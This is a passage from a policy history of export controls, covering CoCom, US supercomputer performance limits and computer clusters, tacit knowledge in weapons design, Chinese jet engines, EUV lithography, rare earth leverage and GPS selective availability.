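CoCom had already begun to give up items it could not control. In the 1980s, makers around the world produced millions of personal computers and sold them through many dealers. The Commerce Department freed the first wave of them for export in January 1985, including IBM's PC-XT, according to *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments. A National Academies panel found in 1991 that American computer companies faced stiffer competition from Europe, Japan and several newly industrialising countries. Europe and Japan were mostly inside CoCom, but newer producers such as South Korea and Taiwan were not.

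The larger changes followed the fall of the Berlin Wall. In June 1990 CoCom's members removed 30 items from the industrial list, loosened controls on 12 more and agreed to replace the list with a shorter "core list". They took Hungary off the list of restricted countries in May 1992. In late 1993 they accepted an American proposal to close CoCom and replace it. The Commerce Department gave the end of the Cold War as the reason at the time. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003) adds that the members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict.

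The end of the Cold War explains CoCom's closure better than lost technical advantage does. If new suppliers had made the controls pointless, governments would have had little reason to keep the list, but they went on using it. A Commerce official told the Select Committee of the United States House of Representatives that the list of CoCom's successor was not very different from CoCom's 1993 list. Governments did give up the veto, and they no longer had a common enemy. The spread of technology had a stronger effect on individual items, such as personal computers, which governments freed from control before the Cold War ended.

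CoCom's looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and included Russia. Its members share a control list and report some of their sales, but none can veto another's exports, and one member may sell what another has just refused to sell. The arrangement had no written list of target countries. An American official said the members had agreed verbally on Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Libya, which left out China.

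### A speed limit for computers

The United States needed only one partner, Japan, to control exports of the fastest computers. Japanese companies began to compete with American supercomputer makers in the early 1980s, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate supercomputer exports, including to countries that CoCom did not cover. At first they kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a numerical performance threshold, and each government got 30 days to review the other's licence applications.

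The limit was set in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS from its hardware alone, mainly from how many operations its processors could perform per second and the length of the numbers they handled. This made the limit easy to apply before a sale, but left out how quickly the computer could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. The first limit was 195 MTOPS. By 2001, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS.

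A buyer outside the group of close allies could sometimes get a supercomputer by accepting safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance, software that recorded every use and limits on who could enter the room. India's weather bureau installed an American Cray supercomputer in 1986 on terms that kept other scientists away from it. Goodman and colleagues report that the cost of foreign machines and the conditions attached to them led Indian institutes to build their own. In 1992 one institute introduced the Param 8600, which combined 64 commercially available foreign processors. India was able to build it without a domestic chip industry that could supply the processors. More than thirty Param systems were later installed, some in Canada, France, Germany, Russia and Britain.

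### Looking for a level worth controlling

Goodman and colleagues set out three conditions for a sensible export limit on computers. Some important military work must need a powerful computer, some hostile or worrying country must be able to do that work, and governments must be able to keep such computers from that country. To test these conditions, the researchers looked for a band between two levels of computer performance.

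The lower edge of the band was the speed of the fastest computer that governments could no longer control. A machine was harder to control if it was small and cheap, if its maker sold many units through dealers, or if a customer could add processors without the maker's help. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such a machine was beyond control two years after it went on sale, because by then the market was mature and owners had begun to resell their machines. This put the lower edge at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, and at more than 16,000 before the end of the decade.

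To set the upper edge, they estimated the least computing power that some 600 American military applications required, using a Defense Department database and interviews with engineers. They asked for the minimum because engineers normally use the fastest machine they can get, whether or not the job needs it. Many applications needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, which any country could already get. One group, which included work on acoustic sensors and radar imaging, needed at least about 7,000. Another, which included military weather forecasting, needed at least about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore give up control of very few applications that other countries could not already run.

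The band was closing from below, and the study forecast that its lower edge would pass the first group of applications in 1997 and the second by 2000. New applications could reopen the band, and the requirements of existing ones could fall as programmers found better methods. In 1998 Goodman and Wolcott repeated the analysis with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They concluded that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past", and that it was getting hard to find an application that met all three conditions strongly.

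The government used the 1995 study to set new limits in January 1996. It sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies needed no licences, and countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and about 45 others were in the third tier. Civilian buyers there could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but military buyers could get only up to 2,000. The civilian limit came from the study. Officials could not explain the military limit to GAO, and it was well below the level described as controllable in the study.

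GAO also objected that the study had not proved its central claim. The study did not measure how many machines leaked to restricted countries or what stopping them would cost, and its estimate of how many units would be too many to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. It covered only American military uses, because the government had too little information about what other countries could do. GAO checked foreign suppliers itself in 1998. American companies' subsidiaries dominated sales abroad, and the few Japanese, German and British competitors faced similar controls at home. GAO concluded that third-tier countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

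Commerce disagreed with GAO, and its Bureau of Export Administration announced in 1998 that the researchers had correctly predicted that machines above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. GAO and Commerce could both be correct, since GAO was asking about foreign manufacturers and the researchers were worried mostly about American machines that passed through dealers and second owners. GAO was right that the researchers had assumed how many machines passed through these channels, but a search for foreign manufacturers could not have measured that number either.

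### The limits from 1993 to 2002

The table gives the limits in MTOPS. Figures before 1996 are the official definition of a supercomputer, and those from 1996 on are the level above which exports to the third tier needed a licence. The dates show when the government adopted or announced each change.

| Date | Military users | Civilian users | Months since last change | Civilian limit as a multiple of the last one |
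|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991, still in force in 1993 | 195 | 195 | – | – |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 32 | 7.7 |
| January 1996, unchanged in 1997 and 1998 | 2,000 | 7,000 | 23 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 | 42 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | 7 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 6 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 5 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 12 | 2.2 |

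From February 1994 to January 2002 the civilian limit doubled every 13.6 months on average. It stayed the same for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in the next two and a half. The limit of 7,000 MTOPS was above the lower edge that Goodman and colleagues had forecast for 1996 but below their forecast for 1997. They had expected the edge to pass 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade, and the limit of January 2001 was more than five times that figure.

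Faster chips were only part of the reason the limit rose. Officials set the August 2000 limit just above 26,000 MTOPS, the speed of an eight-processor machine they expected to be widely available in early 2001. They justified the 2002 limit with a 32-processor machine that approached 190,000 MTOPS. Performance per processor had therefore risen by a factor of about 1.8, from 3,250 to 5,900 MTOPS. The other factor of four came from the number of processors, because officials treated the much larger machine as an ordinary commercial product.

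### Assembling what one could not import

A buyer who could not import a fast computer could link slower ones. In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, two researchers at a NASA centre, connected 16 ordinary personal-computer processors with standard network cables. Their design, which they called Beowulf, ran on Linux, a free operating system, and people elsewhere soon copied it. To forecast the weather on such a cluster, a programmer divides the map into squares and gives each processor a few of them. Each processor calculates the next few minutes for its own squares, sends the values at the edges to the processors handling adjacent squares, and repeats. Free software libraries handle the communication between processors.

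In December 2000 GAO reported that people had built computer clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit of 28,000 then in force, from readily available components that needed no licence. The report included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India. Staff at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory said that people in China and India knew how to build them. GAO called the control system ineffective because it applied to single machines, and buyers could get the same rated power by combining uncontrolled ones.

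Rated power overstates what a cluster can do, because some work has to happen in sequence. If this were 5 per cent of a calculation, a cluster of 64 processors would finish about 15 times as fast as a single processor, and no number of processors could make it more than 20 times as fast. Waiting for messages reduces the gain further. A cluster is therefore a good substitute for jobs such as testing thousands of separate designs, but a poor one for jobs in which every part depends constantly on the others. The Los Alamos staff added that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

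### The case for restraint

The strongest political opposition to higher limits came from the House select committee on China, called the Cox Committee after its chairman, Christopher Cox. The committee published its report in May 1999. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, it found that Chinese buyers had acquired more and more American computers and were linking the smaller ones together. It also found that state-owned companies had close ties to the army, so an American seller often could not tell a civilian customer from a military one, and that China had resisted visits to check where the computers were.

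This worry was based on real cases. A weapons research institute in Changsha obtained a Sun Microsystems computer through a Hong Kong distributor in 1997. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory got at least 16 IBM machines after Washington refused to approve such sales, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. The committee wanted the government to test whether computers were suitable for clustering before approving their export, and to have intelligence agencies assess the threat every year. It also wanted lower limits for China if China refused inspections, and an effort to get other manufacturing countries to adopt similar policies.

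The last recommendation was essential, and the United States did the opposite. In the late 1990s it had been the only Wassenaar member to oppose raising the group's computer limit from 2,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. By 2002 its own limit for the third tier was 190,000, while GAO found that other members' limits were still 28,000. American companies could therefore sell computers without a licence when their foreign competitors needed one. The European Union had formally complained that the United States did not consult it about an earlier increase.

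The defence authorisation act for 1998 required the president to justify each increase in the computer export limit with a report on foreign supply, all the military uses of the computers newly allowed and what those uses would mean for national security. GAO repeatedly found these reports inadequate. The August 2000 report mentioned 22 military applications, although a government-sponsored study listed 172 that ran on computers within the new limit. According to the January 2002 report, ten companies would be selling machines with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors early that year. GAO asked all ten in the spring and found that only Unisys was selling them. The Commerce Department had relied on what the industry told it, and senior officials said they lacked the resources for a formal foreign availability assessment.

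GAO's position was not entirely consistent. In 2000 it said that clusters made the controls ineffective, but in 2002 it warned that the higher limit would give restricted countries computers they had trouble building themselves. The State Department replied that clusters had made effective control impossible. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had found that a cluster was not comparable to a single fast machine. Defense's view fits the technical evidence best, but it supports only a narrow control on machines for jobs clusters do badly. The MTOPS limit could not be used to distinguish those machines because it did not measure how quickly processors exchanged data.

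### What the limits still did

By 2002 the limits prevented few sales. In 2001 companies applied for 16 licences for computers of at least 85,000 MTOPS, and Commerce approved 15, including six for China. Computers at or below the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's requirements. Officials told GAO that they had based the limit on the market and on what they thought they could control, without considering military uses. In effect, they had kept the lower bound of the 1995 study's range and dropped the upper one.

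Licensing gave the government some information and some influence over buyers. When it learned of the computer in Changsha, it got the machine back. After two years of talks, Russia moved the IBM machines from the weapons laboratory to a commercial computing centre. But the number of licences had fallen from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997, which left companies to judge for themselves, in most sales, whether the buyer was civilian. Congress restored some oversight by requiring advance notice of sales and inspections after delivery. By January 2002 about 700 inspections in China were still outstanding, some for computers so old that they no longer needed a licence.

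The limits may also have slowed weapons designers, though how much a faster computer helped them depended on what they already knew. A 1998 Energy Department study, summarised by GAO, found that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme most, particularly if a treaty banned test explosions. Simulating a nuclear explosion requires data from real tests, which few countries have and none sells. India and Pakistan could make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their tests in May 1998. A country designing its first, simple bomb needed only a personal computer.

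The government later replaced MTOPS with a new unit, the weighted teraflop, but kept the tiers and the duty to justify each change. GAO again found, in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), that the president's report did not fully meet the law's requirements.

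## Where knowledge spread but manufacturing capacity did not

A buyer who could not import a supercomputer in 2000 could wire together ordinary processors, which dealers everywhere sold. Jet engines have no such substitute, although the physics behind them is in textbooks. China had been developing its own jet engines since the 1980s, yet in May 2025 the United States could still cut off the engines for China's main airliner. China was meanwhile restricting exports of rare earth magnets. Western factories had no other large supplier, even though chemists everywhere know how to separate rare earths.

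### What documents leave out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi examined how much weapons designers depend on tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only with practice. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compared it to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone can explain. Designers at two American laboratories told them that simulation programs of up to a million lines of code could not replace human judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the designers died without training successors, a government that wanted the bomb again would almost have to reinvent it.

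Attempts to copy the bomb give them some support. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States was about to test. Soviet designers needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original. But the Soviet Union also had to build an industry to make plutonium in a country that the war had wrecked, so missing skill explains only some of the four years.

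Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes a cleaner comparison. The Livermore laboratory, which the US government founded in 1952, had access to everything Los Alamos had written down and did not have to build a nuclear industry first. Its first two test bombs still fizzled, and one explosion was too weak to bring down the tower holding the bomb. This was partly because Livermore's designers were trying new designs, but they had also never built a bomb. Dennis reports that the American laboratories need about ten years to train an excellent astrophysicist to be a capable weapons designer.

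He nevertheless calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without that knowledge fails more often at the start, costs more and takes longer, but a state with enough money and time will probably succeed. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a government willing to take short cuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly. His objection is strong for nuclear weapons, because even a crude one frightens an enemy, but weaker for products that have to be nearly as good as the supplier's, especially if the supplier keeps improving them.

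Skill also matters more when a product takes many steps to make. Suppose a chip takes 500 steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. If each step goes right 99.9 per cent of the time, 61 per cent of the chips work, but at 99 per cent, fewer than one in a hundred do. Two factories following the same published process can differ this much in their yield, the share of products that work. Testing also takes time, and more money can't always shorten it. An engineer looking for a flaw that appears after 5,000 hours has to run an engine continuously for nearly seven months, then test the repaired design for just as long.

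### Jet engines

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. Hotter gas gets more work out of the same fuel, so makers run the gas hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades. The blades survive because makers cast them from special alloys and force cooler air through tiny holes in them. Impurities in the casting, or slight variations in the width of the holes, can destroy an engine.

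*Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), by the military researchers Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, disputes the common theory that rising powers catch up easily by copying. It compares Germany's attempt to match British battleships between 1890 and 1915 with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. The Gillis argue that weapons have become so much more complex that copying is now harder, despite global trade and computer espionage. In an interview, Gady's *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), they explain that stolen designs may be out of date, leave out how to make a material, or contain instructions that make no sense to a reader who was not there. China was a hard test for their theory because it had enormous foreign investment and an extensive spying effort. It had also spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in ten years, but its most advanced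 engines still exploded in ground tests and its engineers had not found out why.

The Gillis make a similar argument about stealth in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). A Soviet physicist explained in a scientific journal in 1962 how to reduce an object's radar reflections, yet more than half a century later, they write, no other country had a stealth bomber like the American B-2. They were replying to Robert Farley's objection that China was still ahead of everyone except the United States. Second place may be worth little, they argued, because one loose fastener can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. This is a fair point about a war with the United States, but a weaker one about a war with a neighbour flying older aircraft. It also matters little for a supplier's leverage, which depends on whether China still has to buy from abroad.

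China used to import its military engines from Russia, but for fighters it mostly no longer does. By September 2025, according to FlightGlobal, Chinese WS-10 engines were widely used in frontline service, and observers believed that the more powerful WS-15 was flying on the J-20 stealth fighter. Steve Russell of GE Aerospace, a leading American engine maker, said Chinese engines were "catching up" but needed an overhaul after hundreds of hours, compared with thousands for American ones. He was speaking at an event where the speakers wanted more American spending on engines, so he had reason to stress both the threat and his company's lead. Still, the engines in service show that the delay the Gillis found was long but not permanent.

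An air force can cope with frequent engine overhauls by buying spare engines. An airline could not afford this, since an aircraft flying ten hours a day reaches 500 hours in less than two months. China's C919 airliner therefore uses the LEAP-1C, made by CFM International, a joint venture of GE and the French company Safran. In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department suspended licences for exports to Comac, the state company that builds the C919. The department told Reuters it was reviewing exports of strategic significance to China. Air Data News' *GE engines for Chinese jets from COMAC are once again authorized* describes the suspension as apparent retaliation for China's restrictions on rare earths in April.

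On July 3 the US government told GE that it could resume shipments. Reuters' *GE Allowed to Resume Jet Engine Shipments to China* (2025) reports that this was part of a deal to restart Chinese exports of rare earth magnets. The United States thus traded engine shipments, along with concessions on chip design software and ethane, for the magnets. AVweb's *U.S. Resumes Sale of Airliner Engines to China* puts the interruption at six weeks and expects little effect on Comac's production. The threat had force because a longer interruption would have stopped the programme.

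Comac's planned replacement is the CJ-1000A, from the state-owned Aero Engine Corporation of China. It is meant to use 7 per cent less fuel than the LEAP-1C, but no airline has tried it yet. Chinese coverage in December 2026, including 于's *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (2026), reports that the engine has passed most of its certification tests and should get its certificate in 2027 or 2028. Engineers test how such an engine performs with ice, water, birds and high altitude. Then they must fit it to the C919 and fly it, because regulators treat new engines on an approved airliner as a major design change. The regulators will recheck the loads on the structure, the airflow over the wing and the flight controls, and inspect the factory.

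The CJ-1000A engine was originally due to enter service in 2020. Analysts now expect it between 2028 and 2030 at the earliest, according to *Auf Luftfahrtschau in Zhuhai wird Neues zum C919-Triebwerk erwartet*, a December 2026 report on the German site airliners.de. Comac is also delivering C919s more slowly than expected, partly because of trouble getting American export licences. American leverage over the C919 has therefore outlasted the 2025 deal.

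### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Chip factories print circuits with light. A lithography machine projects a shrunken pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, and other machines then cut the pattern into the layers beneath. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. The most advanced of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres.

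An EUV machine makes that light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning each droplet into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and guide the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors absorb about 30 per cent of the light at each reflection, so after eleven reflections only about 2 per cent (0.7¹¹) is left to print with. The source therefore has to be very powerful, and the mirrors have to be almost perfectly smooth.

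Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) counts 5,100 suppliers to ASML and more than 100,000 components in each EUV machine. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but chipmakers did not start commercial production with them until 2019. ASML did much of the work in those years with chipmakers, who tested the machines and reported problems. A rival would need equally patient customers as well as its own suppliers of mirrors, lasers and measuring instruments. Nikon also makes immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which project light through water, but it has never brought an EUV machine to market.

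Tacit knowledge has a different effect here than it did at Livermore. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that at first worked only in laboratories with an unusually skilled technician. Later, any laboratory could buy a machine that did the job. Similarly, a chipmaker that buys a machine from ASML gets decades of other people's skill built into it, and comes to depend on ASML.

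In 2019 the United States pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and none has entered the country since. China could still buy many DUV machines and imported about 180 between 2021 and 2024. Its factories can use them to make what the industry calls 7-nanometre chips, by printing a single layer in several passes. The Taiwanese company TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre chips, so China's best production is roughly where TSMC was eight years ago.

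These controls show that a supplier can refuse to sell for a long time without the buyer finding a replacement. Washington was trying to hold back Chinese chipmaking and did not offer the machines on any terms, so the case doesn't show what China would have promised in return for them.

China's first replacements are for the older machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that a Shanghai company delivered five immersion DUV machines to chip factories for testing in July 2026. According to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), Chinese makers were aiming for five such machines a year, while ASML was making 130. China also had an EUV prototype, but it had made no chips by August.

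In October a start-up called Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports the company's claim that 90 per cent of it was Chinese, and puts mass production three to five years away. The sources in ASML's early commercial machines produced about 250 watts. Exposing the same wafer at 15 watts would take about 17 times as long, which is acceptable in a laboratory but too slow for a factory. The start-up also still has to keep the output steady over months.

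Low and colleagues think forecasts should take the late 2030s as a starting estimate for Chinese EUV machines to reach large-scale commercial use, and the mid-2030s for DUV machines good enough to make 7-nanometre chips. They base both dates on how long ASML took, and ASML is the only company with a record in EUV. China has advantages that ASML lacked, including strong state support and the knowledge that the tin-droplet method works, but it starts with weaker suppliers. Other forecasts differ less than they seem to. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, which implies a date between 2034 and 2039. The analyst Dylan Patel expects "pre-commercial" Chinese EUV machines by 2030, but ASML spent thirteen years at that stage.

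### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the strongest permanent magnets, used in motors, wind turbines and guided missiles. The metals occur together in ore and are so alike chemically that separating them is slow. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid, mixes the solution with an organic liquid that takes up one metal slightly more readily than its neighbour, and repeats the mixing step many times. If each stage raised the ratio between two metals by 50 per cent, a plant starting with equal amounts would need 18 stages to make one of them 99.9 per cent pure. Real plants link hundreds of stages because they separate many metals and purify all of them.

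None of this is new, and the United States was the leading producer until the 1980s. But China then built refineries and magnet factories at a scale and price others could not match. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy, published the figures below in April 2026. *Why the rare earth bottleneck comes after the mine* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarises them.

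| Stage, for magnet rare earths in 2024 | China's share | Everyone else's share |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | 40% |
| Refining | 91% | 9% |
| Making sintered permanent magnets | 94% | 6% |

A country with its own mine may therefore still have to send the ore to China, or buy the finished magnets there.

In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven of the heavier rare earths. Shortages followed, and in July the United States restored the engine licences as part of a bargain to end them. In October China announced much broader rules, which would have covered products made entirely in other countries even if Chinese rare earths made up only 0.1 per cent of them. American export rules similarly cover foreign products that contain American parts.

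The second bargain took about a month. On September 29 the US Commerce Department extended its blacklist of foreign companies to any firm at least half owned by companies on the list. After a trade agreement, it suspended that rule for a year from November 10, and China suspended some of its rare earth controls for the same period, according to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025). The two governments were also bargaining over tariffs and other issues, so nobody can say exactly how much China gained by restricting magnets. But it did win the suspension of a rule it had strongly opposed, using a product whose chemistry was publicly known.

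China has since extended the pause on the October rules to January 10, 2027, while the April licences remain in force. Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026) reports that Western governments have committed billions of dollars to other sources. But according to the IEA, all the magnet production planned outside China would meet well under a fifth of world demand in 2035. This comparison somewhat overstates foreign buyers' exposure, because much of that demand is within China, where the export controls do not apply. A disruption in ten years' time could still do a great deal of damage.

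### Why a copied program is different

Anyone who copied PGP could benefit from Philip Zimmermann's skill without learning it. A stolen drawing of a turbine blade is much less useful, because its new owner still has to cast every blade. A. Q. Khan's customers had similar trouble making centrifuges from drawings, although some also ran their programmes badly. A supplier can keep its leverage after losing its secrets if making each unit takes skill, equipment or materials that buyers can't get elsewhere.

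A supplier keeps much less leverage over customers who can manage with something worse, so the same substitute can end its leverage over one customer and leave it almost intact over another. The WS-10 is good enough for China's air force, so foreign engine makers lost their leverage over Chinese fighters years before CFM could lose its leverage over the C919. A Chinese EUV machine that printed a few wafers a day might likewise be useful for making a small number of military chips long before it could supply a phone company.

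When a product is hard to make, its suppliers are protected as a group, but any of them can still lose a customer to another. Uranium enrichment plants were hard to build in the 1970s, yet India could turn to France when the United States refused fuel for Tarapur. ASML has no rival, so one government's refusal is enough to deny China an EUV machine. Few companies make large airliner engines, and most are in countries allied with the United States. If a company elsewhere had been selling an equivalent of the LEAP-1C in 2025, Comac might have turned to it after the American suspension.

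China's position in rare earths rests less on skill that others lack than on having companies with large plants that can lower their prices. A new company with money and patience can learn to refine rare earths, but staying in business against these competitors is harder. China's leverage is therefore strongest against private companies, which have to make a profit, and weaker against a government willing to subsidise a refinery for years.

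*Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, a 2026 commentary on Just Security, describes the same contrast between machines and technology that can be copied in the AI industry. It argues that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose costs and delays on China, while Chinese open-weight models have spread around the world despite American controls on chips.

### Whether denial pays for the substitute

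Jensen Huang complained that American controls on AI chips had driven Chinese companies to make their own. The same complaint could apply to any of these products, but it is especially relevant to those that are hard to make, because companies learn by producing and can produce only if somebody buys. A chip factory that can get ASML's machines has little reason to use a worse Chinese one, but without them it may spend years helping a Chinese manufacturer find the faults in its machines.

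Refusing to sell can make sense even if Huang is right. Suppose a buyer would develop its own version in twenty years if the supplier sold freely, and in fourteen if the supplier refused. Refusing keeps the product out of the buyer's hands for fourteen years, but the supplier gives up six years of later sales and bargaining power. A government worried about what the buyer would do with the product may accept that. A government that hoped to trade access for promises would get none during the fourteen years and have nothing to offer afterward.

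The engine suspension was too brief to deny China much, but it served as a warning. Analysts told AVweb that China would probably speed up work on its own engine. That work had already begun, and the CJ-1000A was five years late by the time of the suspension. China had also long been spending heavily on engines, and the remaining tests depend more on time than on money. The warning probably does more to increase demand for the Chinese engine than to speed its development. Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at a China Southern Airlines base, told the *South China Morning Post* that the aim was a secure supply and more choice for airlines, not the complete replacement of foreign engines. The CJ-1000A doesn't have to be better than the American LEAP-1C to serve that purpose. Once Comac can fall back on it, a threat to withhold the LEAP-1C will provide less leverage, even if airlines still prefer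 the American engine.

Controls on chipmaking equipment have had a more mixed effect. James reports that Chinese companies are selling far more successfully in etching and deposition, the steps that cut into a chip's layers and add new ones, than in lithography. If denial alone produced substitutes, Chinese lithography should have advanced too, since it faced some of the strictest controls. One explanation is that Chinese toolmakers were already closer to their foreign rivals in etching, and captive customers helped them close the remaining gap. Another is that ASML kept selling DUV machines, the older type, to China, so Chinese makers of those machines had no captive customers. Both may be true. China has been refused all EUV machines since 2019, and after seven years it has a prototype and a weak light source. If Low and colleagues' starting date is about right, the refusal will have held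 for nearly two decades.

Buyers of rare earths had an earlier warning in 2010, when China restricted shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute. Japan responded by helping to finance Lynas, an Australian company that became the main refiner outside China. The American company Molycorp also expanded, but prices fell and it went bankrupt in 2015. Most buyers went back to the cheapest supplier once the shortage ended, and in 2024 China still refined 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths.

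The 2025 controls frightened more governments, which are spending more. But new refineries will take years to build and need customers willing to pay extra for magnets from outside China. Each time Beijing extends its suspension of the October rules, that extra cost becomes harder to justify to shareholders, so China may keep its leverage longer by suspending the rules than by enforcing them.

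## Services that the supplier can withdraw

A factory can store rare earth magnets in case China stops selling them, but nobody can store future navigation signals or satellite images. Even after other countries have learned how to provide such a service, its supplier can therefore still cut users off until they build a replacement or find another source.

A supplier can use this power more precisely when it can tell its users apart. An image company with online accounts can block a single customer, much as Washington could withhold fuel from Tarapur without affecting other reactors. Navigation satellites broadcast the same civilian signal to everyone, so a supplier that degrades it to hinder an enemy also hinders its friends.

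### How users repaired the GPS signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a group of American military satellites that also broadcast a free civilian signal. Each satellite sends out the time and its position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive, multiplies this by the speed of light to get the distance, and works out where it is from its distances to four satellites. An error of a ten-millionth of a second in a satellite's clock makes the measured distance wrong by 30 metres.

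From March 25, 1990, the US military deliberately added such errors to the civilian signal under a policy called selective availability. Only authorised receivers could remove them. According to a government briefing note, *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, the errors put positions off by around 100 metres and varied in a way that kept users from quickly averaging them out. The aim was to stop enemies from using GPS to guide weapons. But in September 1990, as American forces gathered for the war against Iraq, the military turned the errors off until the following July because it had too few military receivers and its own troops were using civilian ones.

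Users could cancel the errors without breaking any code. A receiver at a precisely known position can calculate the error in each satellite's signal and broadcast a correction by radio. Nearby receivers get almost the same errors and can subtract them. By the mid-1990s the US Coast Guard was broadcasting free corrections from coastal radio beacons to help ships enter harbours. These corrections reduced the error to less than 10 metres. The Federal Aviation Administration was developing a similar system for aircraft, and other countries were setting up their own beacons.

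One part of the US government was therefore paying to correct errors that another part was deliberately introducing. The corrections also removed natural errors, such as signal delays in the upper atmosphere, so a ship with a beacon receiver got more accurate positions than an undegraded signal alone would have given. Selective availability mostly affected people without the extra equipment, such as hikers and drivers.

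In 1996 President Clinton said he intended to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal by 2006, and he did so on May 1, 2000. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, told civilian users they could now find their position up to ten times more accurately. Via Satellite's *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000) put the expected error at no more than 12 metres 95 per cent of the time and 6 metres half the time. In the first few hours a test receiver had a horizontal error of 2.8 metres, according to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*. The military gave up little, because by then it could jam the civilian signal in a single region while still using its own.

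### Galileo and BeiDou as insurance

The free, accurate GPS signal discouraged companies from competing, because they could not charge less. The European Union wanted private investors to share the cost of Galileo, its own navigation system, but they doubted they could earn enough while GPS was free. The partnership collapsed in 2007, and the EU paid for the system with public money.

Governments were harder to discourage from building their own navigation systems. The European Commission proposed Galileo in February 1999, while the United States was still degrading GPS. European ministers approved the main development money in March 2002, almost two years after the degradation ended. China approved its BeiDou system in 1994 and launched the first satellite in October 2000, five months after Clinton announced the end of the degradation.

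| Service | Available from | Horizontal error |
|---|---|---|
| GPS with selective availability | March 1990 | About 100 m |
| GPS without it | May 2000 | 12 m expected |
| BeiDou, Asia-Pacific | December 2012 | 10 m |
| Galileo, initial services | December 2016 | 4 m design target, for receivers using two frequencies |
| BeiDou, worldwide | July 2020 | 10 m, or 5 m in the Asia-Pacific |
| Galileo, high-accuracy service | January 2023 | About 0.2 m |

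Europe and China built their own satellite navigation systems as insurance against losing access to GPS. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government's own system costs 1 billion a year and that losing satellite navigation in a crisis would cost its economy 100 billion. The system is worth building if the chance of such a loss is above 1 per cent a year. Making GPS more accurate increases the possible loss, because more people come to rely on the signal, but doesn't make the loss less likely. A better free service can therefore strengthen the case for building a rival.

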